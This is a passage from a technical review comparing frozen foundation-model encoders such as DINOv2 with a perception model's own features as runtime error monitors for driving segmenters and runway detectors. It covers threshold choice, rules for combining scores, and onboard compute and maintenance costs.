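Mean IoU rises at every step for all three segmenters. A score unrelated to their errors would have left it roughly unchanged, so Indian images with a low likelihood do seem to be harder for these segmenters. The effect is modest for the number of images it costs. If mean IoU behaved like an average over images, the three quarters that the strictest filter discards would score about 41.6 with the ResNet-50 segmenter, compared with 49.4 for the quarter it keeps. (Mean IoU normally pools the pixels of all images, so this is only a rough figure.)

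Mean accuracy rises by only 1.3 to 2.4 points, and for two of the segmenters it falls slightly at the last step. One possible reason is that IoU, unlike accuracy, depends on how common a class is. Suppose a segmenter finds 60 percent of sidewalk pixels and also labels 1 percent of all other pixels as sidewalk. If sidewalk covers 1 percent of the images, its IoU is 0.30. If sidewalk covers 2 percent, its IoU is 0.40, although the segmenter is no better. The most familiar Indian images may have a class mix closer to that of Cityscapes, which could account for part of the gain in IoU.

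The test also doesn't show what the monitor would do in a vehicle. At the usual 95 percent threshold it would have rejected almost all the Indian images, even in the most familiar quarter, so the table only shows how the scores rank rejected images. Keser and colleagues expect larger gains on a mixture of German and Indian scenes. They are probably right, but the segmenters do better on German scenes anyway, so a filter that only recognised the country would produce such a gain.

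Keser and colleagues conclude that their filter can identify error-prone inputs without access to the segmenter. The evidence supports this for Grounding DINO on Indian roads. They did not repeat the test with DINOv2, which ranked foggy frames very differently, so the result is weak evidence about self-supervised features. They also did not filter by the segmenter's own features or by its confidence. Without those comparisons, it's unclear whether the separate encoder adds anything to what the segmenter already provides.

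Errors peculiar to one segmenter are a further gap, and a short calculation shows why this test can't fill it. Let $e_m(x)$ be the error of segmenter $m$ on image $x$, let $d(x)$ be the average error of all the segmenters on that image, and let $s_m(x) = e_m(x) - d(x)$ be the part peculiar to segmenter $m$. For every image, the peculiar parts add up to zero. If all the segmenters share one novelty score $n$, then

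$$\sum_m \operatorname{Cov}(n, s_m) = \operatorname{Cov}\Big(n, \sum_m s_m\Big) = 0 .$$

If the novelty score rises with the errors peculiar to one segmenter, it must fall with the combined peculiar errors of the other two. This restates the same-alarms argument. On average across the three segmenters, any link between the score and their errors must come from $d$, the difficulty they share. They probably share much of it, since they have the same design and training set.

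### Ranking monitors by the errors they catch

Guérin and colleagues, who defined out-of-model-scope inputs, also tested whether methods that are good at detecting unusual images are good at catching a classifier's errors. The familiar images came from three collections of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which shows house numbers. They paired each collection with nine unfamiliar sets. Three contained new classes, three contained familiar images with changed brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to make a classifier fail. They used two classifiers for each collection, which made 54 scenarios.

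Guérin and colleagues began by using the true labels to simulate a perfect novelty detector, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. On the new-class sets, where the classifier is wrong about every unfamiliar image, all the detector's rejections were justified, but it caught a median of less than 93 percent of the errors. On the altered and attacked images, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many images that the classifier had got right.

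All the errors that the perfect detector missed were on familiar images. How much they matter depends on how rare unfamiliar images are, which a test mixture can hide. If a share $q$ of all images show new classes and the classifier is right on a share $a$ of the familiar ones, the detector catches

$$\frac{q}{q + (1 - q)(1 - a)}$$

of the errors. With $a = 0.93$, about the accuracy of these classifiers on CIFAR-10, and equal numbers of familiar and new images, this comes to 93 percent. If only one image in 100 shows a new class, it falls to 13 percent. Roads are mostly ordinary, so a vehicle is closer to the second case. A monitor that finds every sofa and every cow could still miss most of the perception model's errors.

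Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, testing each pair for a consistent difference across the 54 scenarios. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training images' features and rejects any image whose features fall outside them, clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out at detecting unusual images. Another technique, ReAct, caps unusually large activations before computing a confidence score, and its benefit was also easiest to see when the task was to detect errors. An engineer who chose a monitor by how well it detected unusual images could therefore have picked one that misses more errors.

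Part of the change in the monitors' ranking may come from how strict each one was. Outside-the-Box has no threshold to adjust, while Guérin and colleagues gave the others the threshold with the best F1. A monitor that rejects more images will usually catch more errors, even if it is no better at ranking images. Comparing the monitors at equal alarm rates would have separated strictness from ranking ability.

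The experiments also tested removing misclassified training images from the reference set. For a simple version of Outside-the-Box, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 percent, while average precision across the scenarios stayed at about 68 percent. A single odd training image can greatly enlarge a box, so this method has more to gain from the removal than most methods.

The results show that the frozen encoder's lead in Keser and colleagues' detection tables can't replace a test of whether it catches the perception model's errors. They don't show that a frozen encoder would do badly on such a test, because none of the six monitors uses a separate encoder and a third of the scenarios are deliberate attacks, which are not the main concern on the road.

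### Setting a threshold for unknown problems

A high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists, but the engineer still has to find it before the vehicle encounters the problem. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) studied how well choosing the threshold in advance works when the aim is to reject misclassified images. They used the same three collections and the same kinds of unfamiliar data, and tested four scoring methods on two classifiers per collection, for a total of 24 monitors.

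For each monitor and each type of unfamiliar data, Dang and colleagues chose the threshold on four different sets of labelled images:

- familiar images only
- familiar images and the type of unfamiliar data used in the test
- familiar images and the eight other types
- familiar images and all nine types

Thresholds were best when the engineer knew which type would appear and tuned on that type alone. Adding the eight other types to the tuning data did not make up for not knowing which type would appear. Adding the correct type to those eight made no significant difference, because it was such a small part of the mixture.

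When the coming problem is unknown, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on familiar images alone and choosing the threshold that maximises

$$\sqrt{\text{share of errors rejected} \times \text{share of correct predictions accepted}} .$$

This did significantly better on that measure than tuning with F1 on a broad mixture, and the two approaches tied on F1. The usual F1 criterion also often favoured rejecting everything when Dang and colleagues did not balance the numbers of errors and correct predictions, which happened in 116 of 864 experiments.

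The broad mixture fails because the relationship between novelty and error varies from problem to problem. A strongly altered image may get a high novelty score even though the classifier labels it correctly, while an attack may cause an error but barely change the score. Pooling such cases spreads out the scores of both errors and correct predictions, so the resulting threshold suits neither kind of case. Driving data could have the same effect if it combines light fog that the segmenter handles well with ordinary streets that it misreads. An alarm threshold tuned on fog, rain and night images may not suit snow.

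This procedure can also fit a frozen-encoder monitor to a particular perception model. The engineer would run the model on familiar labelled images, record its errors, and choose the novelty-score threshold that best separates them from its correct outputs. This works only if the novelty score is somewhat related to errors on familiar frames, because otherwise the chosen threshold mostly reflects noise.

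### Runway detection

Two 2026 studies of vision-based aircraft landing use the term out-of-model-scope, but only one counts a model's errors on ordinary images. Dario and colleagues, whose two monitors for a runway detector were described earlier, count an image as an error if the detector misses the runway or draws a false box. They require a strict 70 percent overlap between the true and predicted boxes.

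Dario and colleagues also tested the feature monitor and the image-statistics monitor together. Each monitor alone caught errors in about 4 percent of all images, and together they caught errors in 7.1 percent. Dario and colleagues present this result, which is close to the sum, as evidence that the two are complementary.

Rejecting images at random would have worked about as well as adding the image-statistics monitor. That monitor rejects 19.1 percent of all images, and the feature monitor misses errors in 16.2 percent of all images. Rejecting 19.1 percent at random would therefore catch errors in another $0.191 \times 16.2 \approx 3.1$ percent of images, for a total of 7.1 percent, the same as the measured result. False alarms would make up 20.6 percent of all images, compared with the measured 20.2 percent. Two monitors can therefore appear complementary merely because the second one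 rejects more images.

Dario and colleagues' third monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the system was designed for. Together, the three monitors caught about 48 percent of the errors, but they also rejected 39 percent of the images the detector had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the system available too rarely for safety-critical use.

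Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, fine-tuned the smallest DINOv2 network to locate the four corners of a runway. They then found 512 directions in its embeddings and could approximate almost any patch embedding by combining eight of them. Some directions respond to runway markings and edges, and others to the look of a particular simulator or satellite map. Their monitor is a simple classifier that checks which directions are active in an image. By design, it flags an image as untrustworthy unless enough of the right directions are active.

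Valentin and colleagues found that the monitor, using only about 34 of the 512 directions, distinguished crops that contain the runway from crops that don't with an AUROC of 0.96. This is useful because the network always outputs four corners, so it is bound to be wrong when there is no runway. But the result doesn't show whether the monitor can find the ordinary runway images on which the network errs.

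On test images that contain the runway, the median corner error was 1.9 pixels, but the mean was 4.4 because a minority of images had much larger errors. Valentin and colleagues warn that errors above two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. A direct test would check whether the monitor gives lower trust to the images with large errors. Since the model was fine-tuned from DINOv2, the same monitor could also run on the original encoder, which would show what fine-tuning adds or removes.

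### The closest comparison so far

No published driving study seems to have applied both a frozen-encoder score and a score from the network's own features to the same network and counted that network's errors. The nearest equivalent uses general photographs. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tried to predict when YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, would miss a person in COCO images. They call an image unsafe if the detector misses anyone in it.

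Several of their baselines are plain novelty scores. One, called ViM, finds the main directions of variation in the training features and measures how much of a new feature vector $z$ lies outside them:

$$s = \lVert (I - P)\, z \rVert ,$$

where $P$ projects onto those directions. Zimmermann and colleagues applied this rule to the detector's internal features and also to embeddings from the original DINO. The scoring rule, the detector and the errors are then the same for both, which is the comparison that Keser and colleagues' benchmark lacks.

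Each monitor's threshold allows false alarms on 5 percent of safe images. The table gives the percentage of people the detector finds in the images each monitor accepts. The last column averages the results over six sets of unusual images, including the sketches and bad weather shown separately.

| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Sketches | Bad weather | Six unusual sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 24.9 | 66.1 | 29.1 |
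| Nearest neighbours, detector's features | 65.1 | 32.7 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| ViM, detector's features | 65.5 | 34.1 | 67.3 | 32.4 |
| ViM, DINO embeddings | 65.2 | 34.0 | 66.6 | 31.7 |
| Classifier trained on labelled misses, DINO embeddings | 69.1 | 26.3 | 65.2 | 30.0 |

On ordinary photographs, none of the novelty scores does much better than accepting every image. The two versions of ViM differ by 0.3 points, which is too little to favour either. Zimmermann and colleagues also report that the scores on the detector's own features separate unsafe images from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.54, barely above guessing. These results agree with Guérin and colleagues' argument that many errors on familiar data have little to do with novelty.

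The tie is more informative because the DINO score used information from the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted the novelty scores only to images in which the detector had found everyone, so the DINO reference set excluded the detector's known failures. YOLOv8 misses more than a third of the people in the test photographs. If it does nearly as badly on the training images, this filter removed many of them. Even so, the DINO score did not usefully predict errors on ordinary images.

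Novelty scores help more on unusual images. On sketches, both versions of ViM raise the share of people found from 25 to 34 percent. In bad weather, the detector's own features have a small advantage. These differences are hard to interpret because Zimmermann and colleagues set the thresholds on ordinary photographs and left them unchanged. The monitors therefore no longer have equal alarm rates, and one score may reject many more sketches than another.

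A classifier trained on DINO embeddings and labelled examples of missed people reached 69.1 percent on ordinary photographs, so the embeddings contain some information about when YOLOv8 fails that the plain scores don't use. The advantage mostly disappeared on the unusual sets, and in bad weather the result was slightly worse than with no monitor.

The study is limited as evidence about driving. It covers only one detector, YOLOv8, and doesn't separate errors that any detector would make from those specific to YOLOv8. Its plain novelty score also uses the original DINO, not DINOv2. Still, it is the best available evidence on the central question, and it gives neither position much support on ordinary images.

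### An experiment that would answer the question

The data and networks needed for a proper test on roads already exist. Keser and Knoll predicted driving detectors' errors from the detectors' own features, and the earlier benchmark supplied scores from frozen encoders. The test would have to evaluate both approaches in one experiment, against the same errors.

An engineer could train four segmenters on the same Cityscapes images, two with ResNet-50 encoders and two with transformers, varying the starting weights within each pair. Galesso and colleagues found that the two designs differ greatly in how well their features suit distance scoring, so a test with only one design could mislead. Each segmenter would have a nearest-neighbour monitor built on that segmenter's features. A single DINOv2 monitor would use the same scoring rule and reference images for all four. The baselines would be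 the segmenters' confidence and random alarms.

Under some definitions of an error, a monitor can score well by detecting something trivial, such as the number of people in an image. Suppose a detector finds each person with probability 0.643, independently of the others. Under Zimmermann and colleagues' definition, an image of one person is then unsafe 36 percent of the time, and an image of ten people 99 percent of the time. Measuring error as the share of people or road users that the segmenter misses would reduce this problem.

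Results for clear weather, fog, rain, night and snow should also be reported separately. If a test had equal numbers of day and night frames, and a segmenter failed on 5 percent of the day frames and 30 percent of the night frames, a monitor that only detects darkness would predict failures with an AUROC of 0.72. Yet it couldn't tell which night frames the segmenter fails on. ACDC's paired clear-weather images would help show how much of a monitor's success comes from recognising the condition.

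Within each condition, every monitor should raise an alarm on the same share of frames, say 5 percent. The engineer could then divide the failures into those that all four segmenters share and those that only some of them make. On shared failures, the frozen DINOv2 encoder has a fair chance of detecting more than the segmenters' own monitors do, especially where the segmenters' features look ordinary. If DINOv2 flags clearly more than 5 percent of the failures that a segmenter's own monitor misses, it adds information that the monitor lacks.

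Model-specific failures need a different measure. A frame on which only one segmenter fails may still be harder than average, so DINOv2 could flag such frames more often than chance without containing any information about which segmenter is wrong. To isolate that information, the engineer could take two segmenters and look only at frames where exactly one fails. Each segmenter's own monitor would rank all the test frames from least to most novel, and the engineer would measure how often the failing segmenter's monitor ranks the frame as more novel than the other monitor does. A result of 50 percent would mean that the segmenters' own features contain no usable information about which one is wrong. DINOv2 gives each frame the same rank for both segmenters, so it can't do better than 50 percent.

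This test needs more frames than the standard Cityscapes validation set provides. If each segmenter fails on one frame in ten and their failures have the correlation of 0.60 that Gottschalk and colleagues measured, exactly one of a pair will fail on about 72 frames in 1,000. The 500 validation images would yield 36 such frames and a standard error of about 8 percentage points, too large to distinguish 60 percent from 50. The engineer could instead group the 2,975 training images by city, train on all but one group, test on that group, and repeat until every image has been tested. That would yield about 214 such frames and a standard error of about 3.4 points.

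## Combining the two kinds of feature and paying for a second network

An engineer can combine a frozen encoder with information about the perception model in three ways. The monitor can compare new scenes only with those the vehicle handled well, the perception model can use a general-purpose encoder, or the vehicle can run two monitors and combine their scores. All three options connect the monitor more closely to the perception model, but they reduce its independence, require labelling or add computing time.

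### Storing only the scenes that went well

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) builds the reference set from observations in which the robot was "safe and reliable". Ronecker and colleagues do the same with DINOv2 patches. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) applies the idea to robots by measuring how much their observations and actions differ from those of successful runs.

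Bayes' rule shows what this adds. If $f$ is a frame's embedding and the monitor uses the density of successful frames, its novelty score is

$$-\log p(f \mid \text{success}) = -\log p(f) - \log P(\text{success} \mid f) + \log P(\text{success}) .$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary novelty score, which is the same for every perception model trained on the same images. The second depends on how often this model succeeds on frames with that embedding, and the third is a constant.

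The model-specific term is usually small. If a model's success rate on one kind of frame falls from 100 to 70 percent, the score rises by only 0.36. If DINOv2's smallest embeddings, which have 384 numbers, formed a single Gaussian cloud, the ordinary novelty score would have a standard deviation of about 14 among familiar frames. Even a success rate of one in 1,000 would add only 6.9 to the score. The method works best when a model fails on every frame of some kind, because the reference set then contains nothing similar.

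A scene that the model misreads still gets a low novelty score if it looks like a reference scene that the model handled correctly. Suppose a segmenter handles seven of ten dusk scenes with cyclists and misreads the other three. An engineer removes the three failures from the reference set, but the next misread cyclist still closely matches one of the seven successes. This may be why novelty scores hardly predicted a person detector's errors on ordinary photographs in Zimmermann and colleagues' study, even though the reference set left out the detector's known failures.

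A model that makes few errors on its training images also leaves little to remove. In *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) conclude from a similar difficulty that a monitor needs other quantities from inside the model. Recordings the model wasn't trained on would also help, because the model should fail more often on them.

Safe driving is also only a rough sign of correct perception. A car can safely pass a crate in the next lane even if the segmenter labels the crate as road, and the reference set then contains a perception error. Selecting frames by the segmenter's errors would avoid this, but someone would have to label the frames.

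In Sinha and colleagues' test in the CARLA simulator, the false alarm rate depended heavily on which routes the reference set covered. When the set included ordinary frames from the routes where the anomalies appeared, the monitor using CLIP embeddings detected 86 percent of anomalies and raised false alarms on 5 percent of ordinary frames. When the set covered only routes without anomalies, false alarms rose to 57 percent. Sinha and colleagues explain that CLIP is sensitive to small visual differences on a new route that don't affect safety.

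How they set the threshold may have contributed. They score each stored frame against all the others and use the 95th percentile of those scores. In a video, the closest other frame is often the next one, which makes the threshold too strict for new routes. Ronecker and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the whole drive when they score one of its frames.

### Building perception on the frozen encoder

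If the perception model already uses a frozen encoder, the monitor can reuse its embeddings with little extra computation. Hayes, Sistu and Eising (2025) built such a perception model, but not a monitor, in *Revisiting Birds Eye View Perception Models with Frozen Foundation Models*. They modified Lift-Splat-Shoot, a network that turns camera images into an overhead map of vehicles. Replacing its trained image network with the largest DINOv2 and a pre-trained depth network raised the overlap between the predicted and true maps (IoU) from 33.0 to 41.9.

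Most of the gain came from the depth network, which reached 40.5 with the original image features. DINOv2 added 1.4 points, or 3.0 when Hayes and colleagues used half the training data. The smallest DINOv2 scored 40.1 with the same depth network, slightly below the 40.5 from the original features. Hayes and colleagues note that frozen DINOv2 does poorly in Simple-BEV, a newer overhead-map network. A carmaker might therefore choose a shared encoder to save computation or training data, but can't count on it for better accuracy.

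Other driving systems use frozen features for robustness. *The Constant Eye* (2026) describes a planner in which only a small adapter and the planning layers learn, while DINOv3 stays frozen. *Dino-Diffusion Modular Designs Bridge the Cross-Domain Gap in Autonomous Parking* (2025) reports that a simulated car parked successfully more often with DINOv2 frozen than with DINOv2 trained for the task. When the surroundings changed in appearance, the frozen features also changed 70 percent less than those of a conventional trained network. (The two networks may scale their features differently, so the 70 percent is only a rough guide.)

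Features that barely change in fog make a poor fog detector, but this matters less when the perception model uses the same features, because its output probably barely changes either. If perception uses a separate ResNet segmenter, fog could degrade the segmentation without changing the detector's score much.

Sharing an encoder is riskier for detecting unfamiliar objects, because a crate with road-like embeddings can mislead both the perception model and the monitor, as it can in PixOOD. Even with a shared encoder, a plain novelty score isn't specific to the perception model, so the monitor would also have to use that model's outputs.

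*DriveZero* (2026) goes further by training one driving encoder to reproduce the features of several frozen foundation models. A monitor could use this encoder instead of running the original models, but both perception and monitoring would lack any detail the encoder failed to reproduce.

### Fine-tuning the encoder for segmentation

An engineer can also train all of a general-purpose encoder to segment streets. *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024) did this with DINOv2 and Cityscapes. Its novelty score is just low confidence in the predicted class. The challenge tested unfamiliar objects and ordinary segmentation errors, including those in bad weather.

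The next table gives each system's combined score for finding unfamiliar objects, its AUROC for separating wrongly classified pixels from correctly classified ones, and its segmentation accuracy (mean IoU), all in percent. DeiT III is a transformer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs.

| System | Unfamiliar objects | Own errors | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L, fine-tuned | 84.8 | 92.3 | 75.9 |
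| DINOv2 ViT-S, fine-tuned | 70.6 | 91.8 | 66.5 |
| DeiT III ViT-S, fine-tuned | 47.6 | 89.2 | 44.9 |
| DINOv2 ViT-G with Mask2Former, fine-tuned | 92.1 | 87.9 | 78.2 |
| PixOOD, frozen DINOv2 | 79.1 | 73.1 | 64.8 |

Broad pre-training still helps after fine-tuning. The two ViT-S networks are the same size and have the same simple output layer and fine-tuning, but DINOv2 scores 23 points higher than DeiT III on unfamiliar objects. The fine-tuned ViT-L with smaller patches reached 88.1, the best result among networks with a simple output layer.

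PixOOD and the fine-tuned ViT-S segment almost equally well, but PixOOD's score is much worse at ranking its own errors (73.1 compared with 91.8). Low confidence picks out pixels that could belong to either of two familiar classes, while PixOOD's score mainly measures whether a patch fits its predicted class. The two systems make different errors, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the encoder, but it is evidence from road scenes that a strong novelty score can be a mediocre error detector. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports almost no correlation (−0.05) across all submissions between the combined scores for unfamiliar objects and for reliable segmentation.

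*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, October 2025) uses a fine-tuned network's features as well as its outputs. The features come from InternImage, a large convolutional encoder, in a segmenter already trained on Cityscapes. The method needs no further training. It divides an image's features into five clusters and checks the largest logit at each pixel. If more than 30 percent of a cluster's pixels have a largest logit below 1.5, it marks the whole cluster as unfamiliar.

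The table compares two sizes of InternImage with cDNP, which measures distances in a segmenter's features. Nayal and colleagues used slightly different settings for ADE-OoD, a benchmark built from general photo collections.

| Method | RoadAnomaly: AP / FPR95 | ADE-OoD: AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| InternImage-B, 128 million parameters | 37.3 / 70.4 | 33.1 / 72.2 |
| InternImage-L, 256 million parameters | 50.0 / 61.6 | 48.8 / 69.4 |
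| cDNP | 85.6 / 9.8 | 62.4 / 39.2 |

These results are weak, but they are a poor test of the fine-tuned features. The method uses the features only to group pixels, then uses the logits to identify unfamiliar groups. It never compares the features with a reference set. It also classifies an obstacle the same way as any part of the road in the same cluster. A nearest-neighbour score on InternImage's features would be more informative.

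### Rules for joining two scores

The simplest way to combine two monitors is to raise an alarm when either one does. Suppose the perception model fails on 100 of 10,000 frames. One monitor uses the model's own features and the other uses a frozen encoder. Each catches 60 failures and raises false alarms on 5 percent of the other 9,900 frames, or 495. If the monitors' errors are independent, both miss 16 of the 100 failures. The combined rule then catches 84 failures and raises about 965 false alarms, which is 24 more detections and about 470 more false alarms than one monitor alone. If the two monitors catch 50 of the same failures, the combined rule catches only 70.

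A fair comparison holds the total false alarm rate fixed, because a single monitor would also catch more failures with a looser threshold. The next table gives the percentage of failures each rule catches at a total false alarm rate of 5 percent. It assumes independent, normally distributed scores and equally good monitors. In the last column, only one of the monitors responds to the failure.

| Rule | Both monitors respond | Only one responds |
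|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 60 | 60 or 5 |
| Either alarm | 73 | 49 |
| Sum of the scores | 85 | 38 |
| Both must agree | 76 | 20 |

Summing the scores works best when both monitors respond, because two moderately high scores add up to a high one. When only one responds, the other adds noise, and the either-alarm rule does better. The either-alarm rule is therefore the natural choice if the frozen encoder was added to catch what the perception model overlooks.

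Adding two scores can even hide an unfamiliar input. In an example from Magesh and colleagues, such an input raises one score by a standard deviation and lowers the other by the same amount, so the sum does not change. In Keser and colleagues' benchmark, a nearest-neighbour score on the segmenter's features tended to rate synthetic rain as more familiar than clear weather, so adding it to a frozen encoder's score could hide the rain.

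Before adding two scores, an engineer has to put them on a common scale. cDNP rescales by the extremes in the training images, so one odd pixel can determine the scale. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) instead subtracts each score's mean on correctly classified familiar images and divides by its standard deviation. It then gives the established detector twice the weight of the new one, without tuning the weights. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) converts scores to p-values because their distributions can differ in shape even after rescaling.

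A p-value here is roughly the share of familiar calibration frames that score at least as high as the new frame. With $n$ calibration frames, the version that Magesh and colleagues use is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration frames scoring at least as high}}{1 + n} .$$

For two scores and a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the basic form of their rule raises an alarm if either p-value is at most 0.025 or both are at most 0.05. They tighten the thresholds further to guarantee a limit on false alarms even when the scores depend on each other. The guarantee applies only to familiar frames like those used for calibration, so it wouldn't cover frames from a new city.

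Requiring two monitors to agree can remove false alarms that one of them makes systematically. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) uses SAM 2 to outline the road and flag areas where the model's confidence is low. A second network estimates depth, and the method drops flagged areas that are flush with the road, such as manhole covers. The depth check raised region F1 from 23.0 to 33.7 on a set of street-obstacle videos, but only from 48.9 to 49.6 on Lost and Found. It may also discard flat debris, which Varghese and colleagues accept because they consider it usually less dangerous.

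Sinha and colleagues save time by running the slower second check only after the first one raises an alarm. In their drone experiment, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the first check, an embedding monitor, and a language model then classified landing as safe. The second check can't catch anything the first one misses. The planner keeps several escape routes open so that the drone stays safe while it waits for the language model.

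If labelled errors are available, a small model can learn how to weigh the scores. The simplest version is logistic regression,

$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(a + b_1 s_1 + b_2 s_2))} ,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two scores and the fitting procedure chooses $a$, $b_1$ and $b_2$. A score that says little about this perception model's errors gets a weight near zero. This rule still adds the scores, so it can't imitate an either-alarm rule. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) allows more general alarm regions, provided that raising one score never turns an alarm off. More flexible rules need more labelled errors, and weights learned in rain may be wrong in snow.

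*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) reports that adding scores sometimes made detection worse. *TriScore* (2026) tested combinations on adversarial attacks and found that three existing detectors together beat its own method on two transformers, but only when it combined their rankings instead of averaging their scores. Both papers study image classifiers, so neither shows how much a driving segmenter would gain from a second encoder.

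### Speed and energy in the vehicle

A frozen encoder can run fast enough to keep up with a camera. De Martino and colleagues sped up PixOOD on the Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles. With the smallest DINOv2 and images 640 pixels wide, the original software ran at 4.2 frames per second and the final version at 75. Energy use fell to 0.44 joules per frame, from at least 1.80.

Most of the original delay came from PixOOD's scoring step, not from DINOv2. The software sent each frame's results from the graphics processor to the main processor, which scored one class at a time. de Martino and colleagues moved this step to the graphics processor, raising the speed to about 16 frames per second. For the final version, they calculated each class's scores in advance on a grid of 200 by 200 points, so the monitor only has to look up and interpolate a value. The rest of the speedup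 came from compiling the whole system for the hardware and using 16-bit numbers. In the 16-bit version, the compiled attention step gave useless output on the Orin until they replaced it.

The monitor's speed and best accuracy come from different settings. It reaches 75 frames per second at 640 pixels. At 896 pixels, the speed falls to 35.5 frames per second and the energy rises to 1.00 joule per frame. Its AP of 87.5 on the road region of Lost and Found comes from images 2,048 pixels wide. At 640 pixels, the average obstacle in that dataset would be smaller than one patch. De Martino and colleagues don't report a speed for the full resolution.

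At 25 frames per second, the 640-pixel version would occupy the graphics processor for a third of the time and draw about 11 watts. That is manageable for one camera, but six cameras would produce 150 frames per second, twice what the Orin can process even with no perception model running. The measurements also leave out image loading and count only the graphics processor's energy use.

Larger encoders need much more computation. DINOv2's four versions have about 21 million, 86 million, 300 million and 1.1 billion parameters, and many of PixOOD's best results use the 300-million-parameter version. A monitor that uses the perception model's own features avoids this extra computation, because the vehicle computes those features anyway.

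### Storing and searching the reference set

For whole frames, the reference set requires very few resources. Sinha and colleagues found that comparing embeddings took negligible time relative to computing them. Patches require far more resources. The next table estimates the memory and computation needed for the smallest DINOv2, with 384 numbers per embedding, four bytes per number, and Cityscapes images at full resolution. The last column counts the multiplications needed to compare one new frame with every stored vector.

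| Reference set | Vectors | Memory | Multiplications per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| One embedding per training image | 2,975 | 5 MB | 1 million |
| PixOOD, 1,000 per class | 19,000 | 29 MB | 78 billion |
| As many as cDNP normally keeps | 100,000 | 154 MB | 409 billion |
| Every training patch | 32 million | 49 GB | 130 trillion |

Running the encoder on such a frame takes about 1.3 trillion multiplications. Searching 100,000 vectors adds about a third to that, while an exact search of every training patch would take 100 times as many multiplications as the encoder.

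The engineer has to keep only some of the patches, which reduces accuracy somewhat. Galesso and colleagues tried up to a million reference vectors from a segmenter's features, and detection was still improving at a million. They settled on 100,000 because searching larger sets was too slow. With 100,000 vectors, random selection did nearly as well as more careful methods, and it saves preparation time.

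### What to refit after a change

A separate encoder is easier to maintain if engineers retrain the perception model often. The table lists the work each kind of monitor needs after a change.

| Change | Separate frozen encoder | Perception model's own features |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the same images | Nothing, unless the reference set or threshold depends on the model's errors | Recompute all features, refit the score and threshold |
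| Adding training images | Embed the new images and refit the score | The same full refit, after retraining |
| Changing the list of classes | Nothing for a plain whole-frame score; refit the class models in PixOOD | The same full refit, after retraining |
| Replacing the frozen encoder | Recompute all embeddings, refit the score and threshold | Nothing |

A fine-tuned encoder's embeddings change with every training run, so it needs the same work as the perception model's own features. With a shared frozen encoder, engineers can retrain the perception layers without recomputing the embeddings. But PixOOD also contains trained parts, so de Martino and colleagues had to fit one version for streets and another for railways, even though DINOv2 was unchanged.

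If the monitor uses the perception model's own features, the engineer has to test it again after each update as well as refit it, because retraining can make the segmenter more accurate while making the monitor worse.

A separate encoder has the opposite problem, because its score can change when the perception model's behaviour hasn't. For example, adding snowy training images to the reference set will largely stop the alarms in snow, even if the retrained segmenter still fails there. Before adding them, the engineer should check the segmenter on snowy images it hasn't seen.
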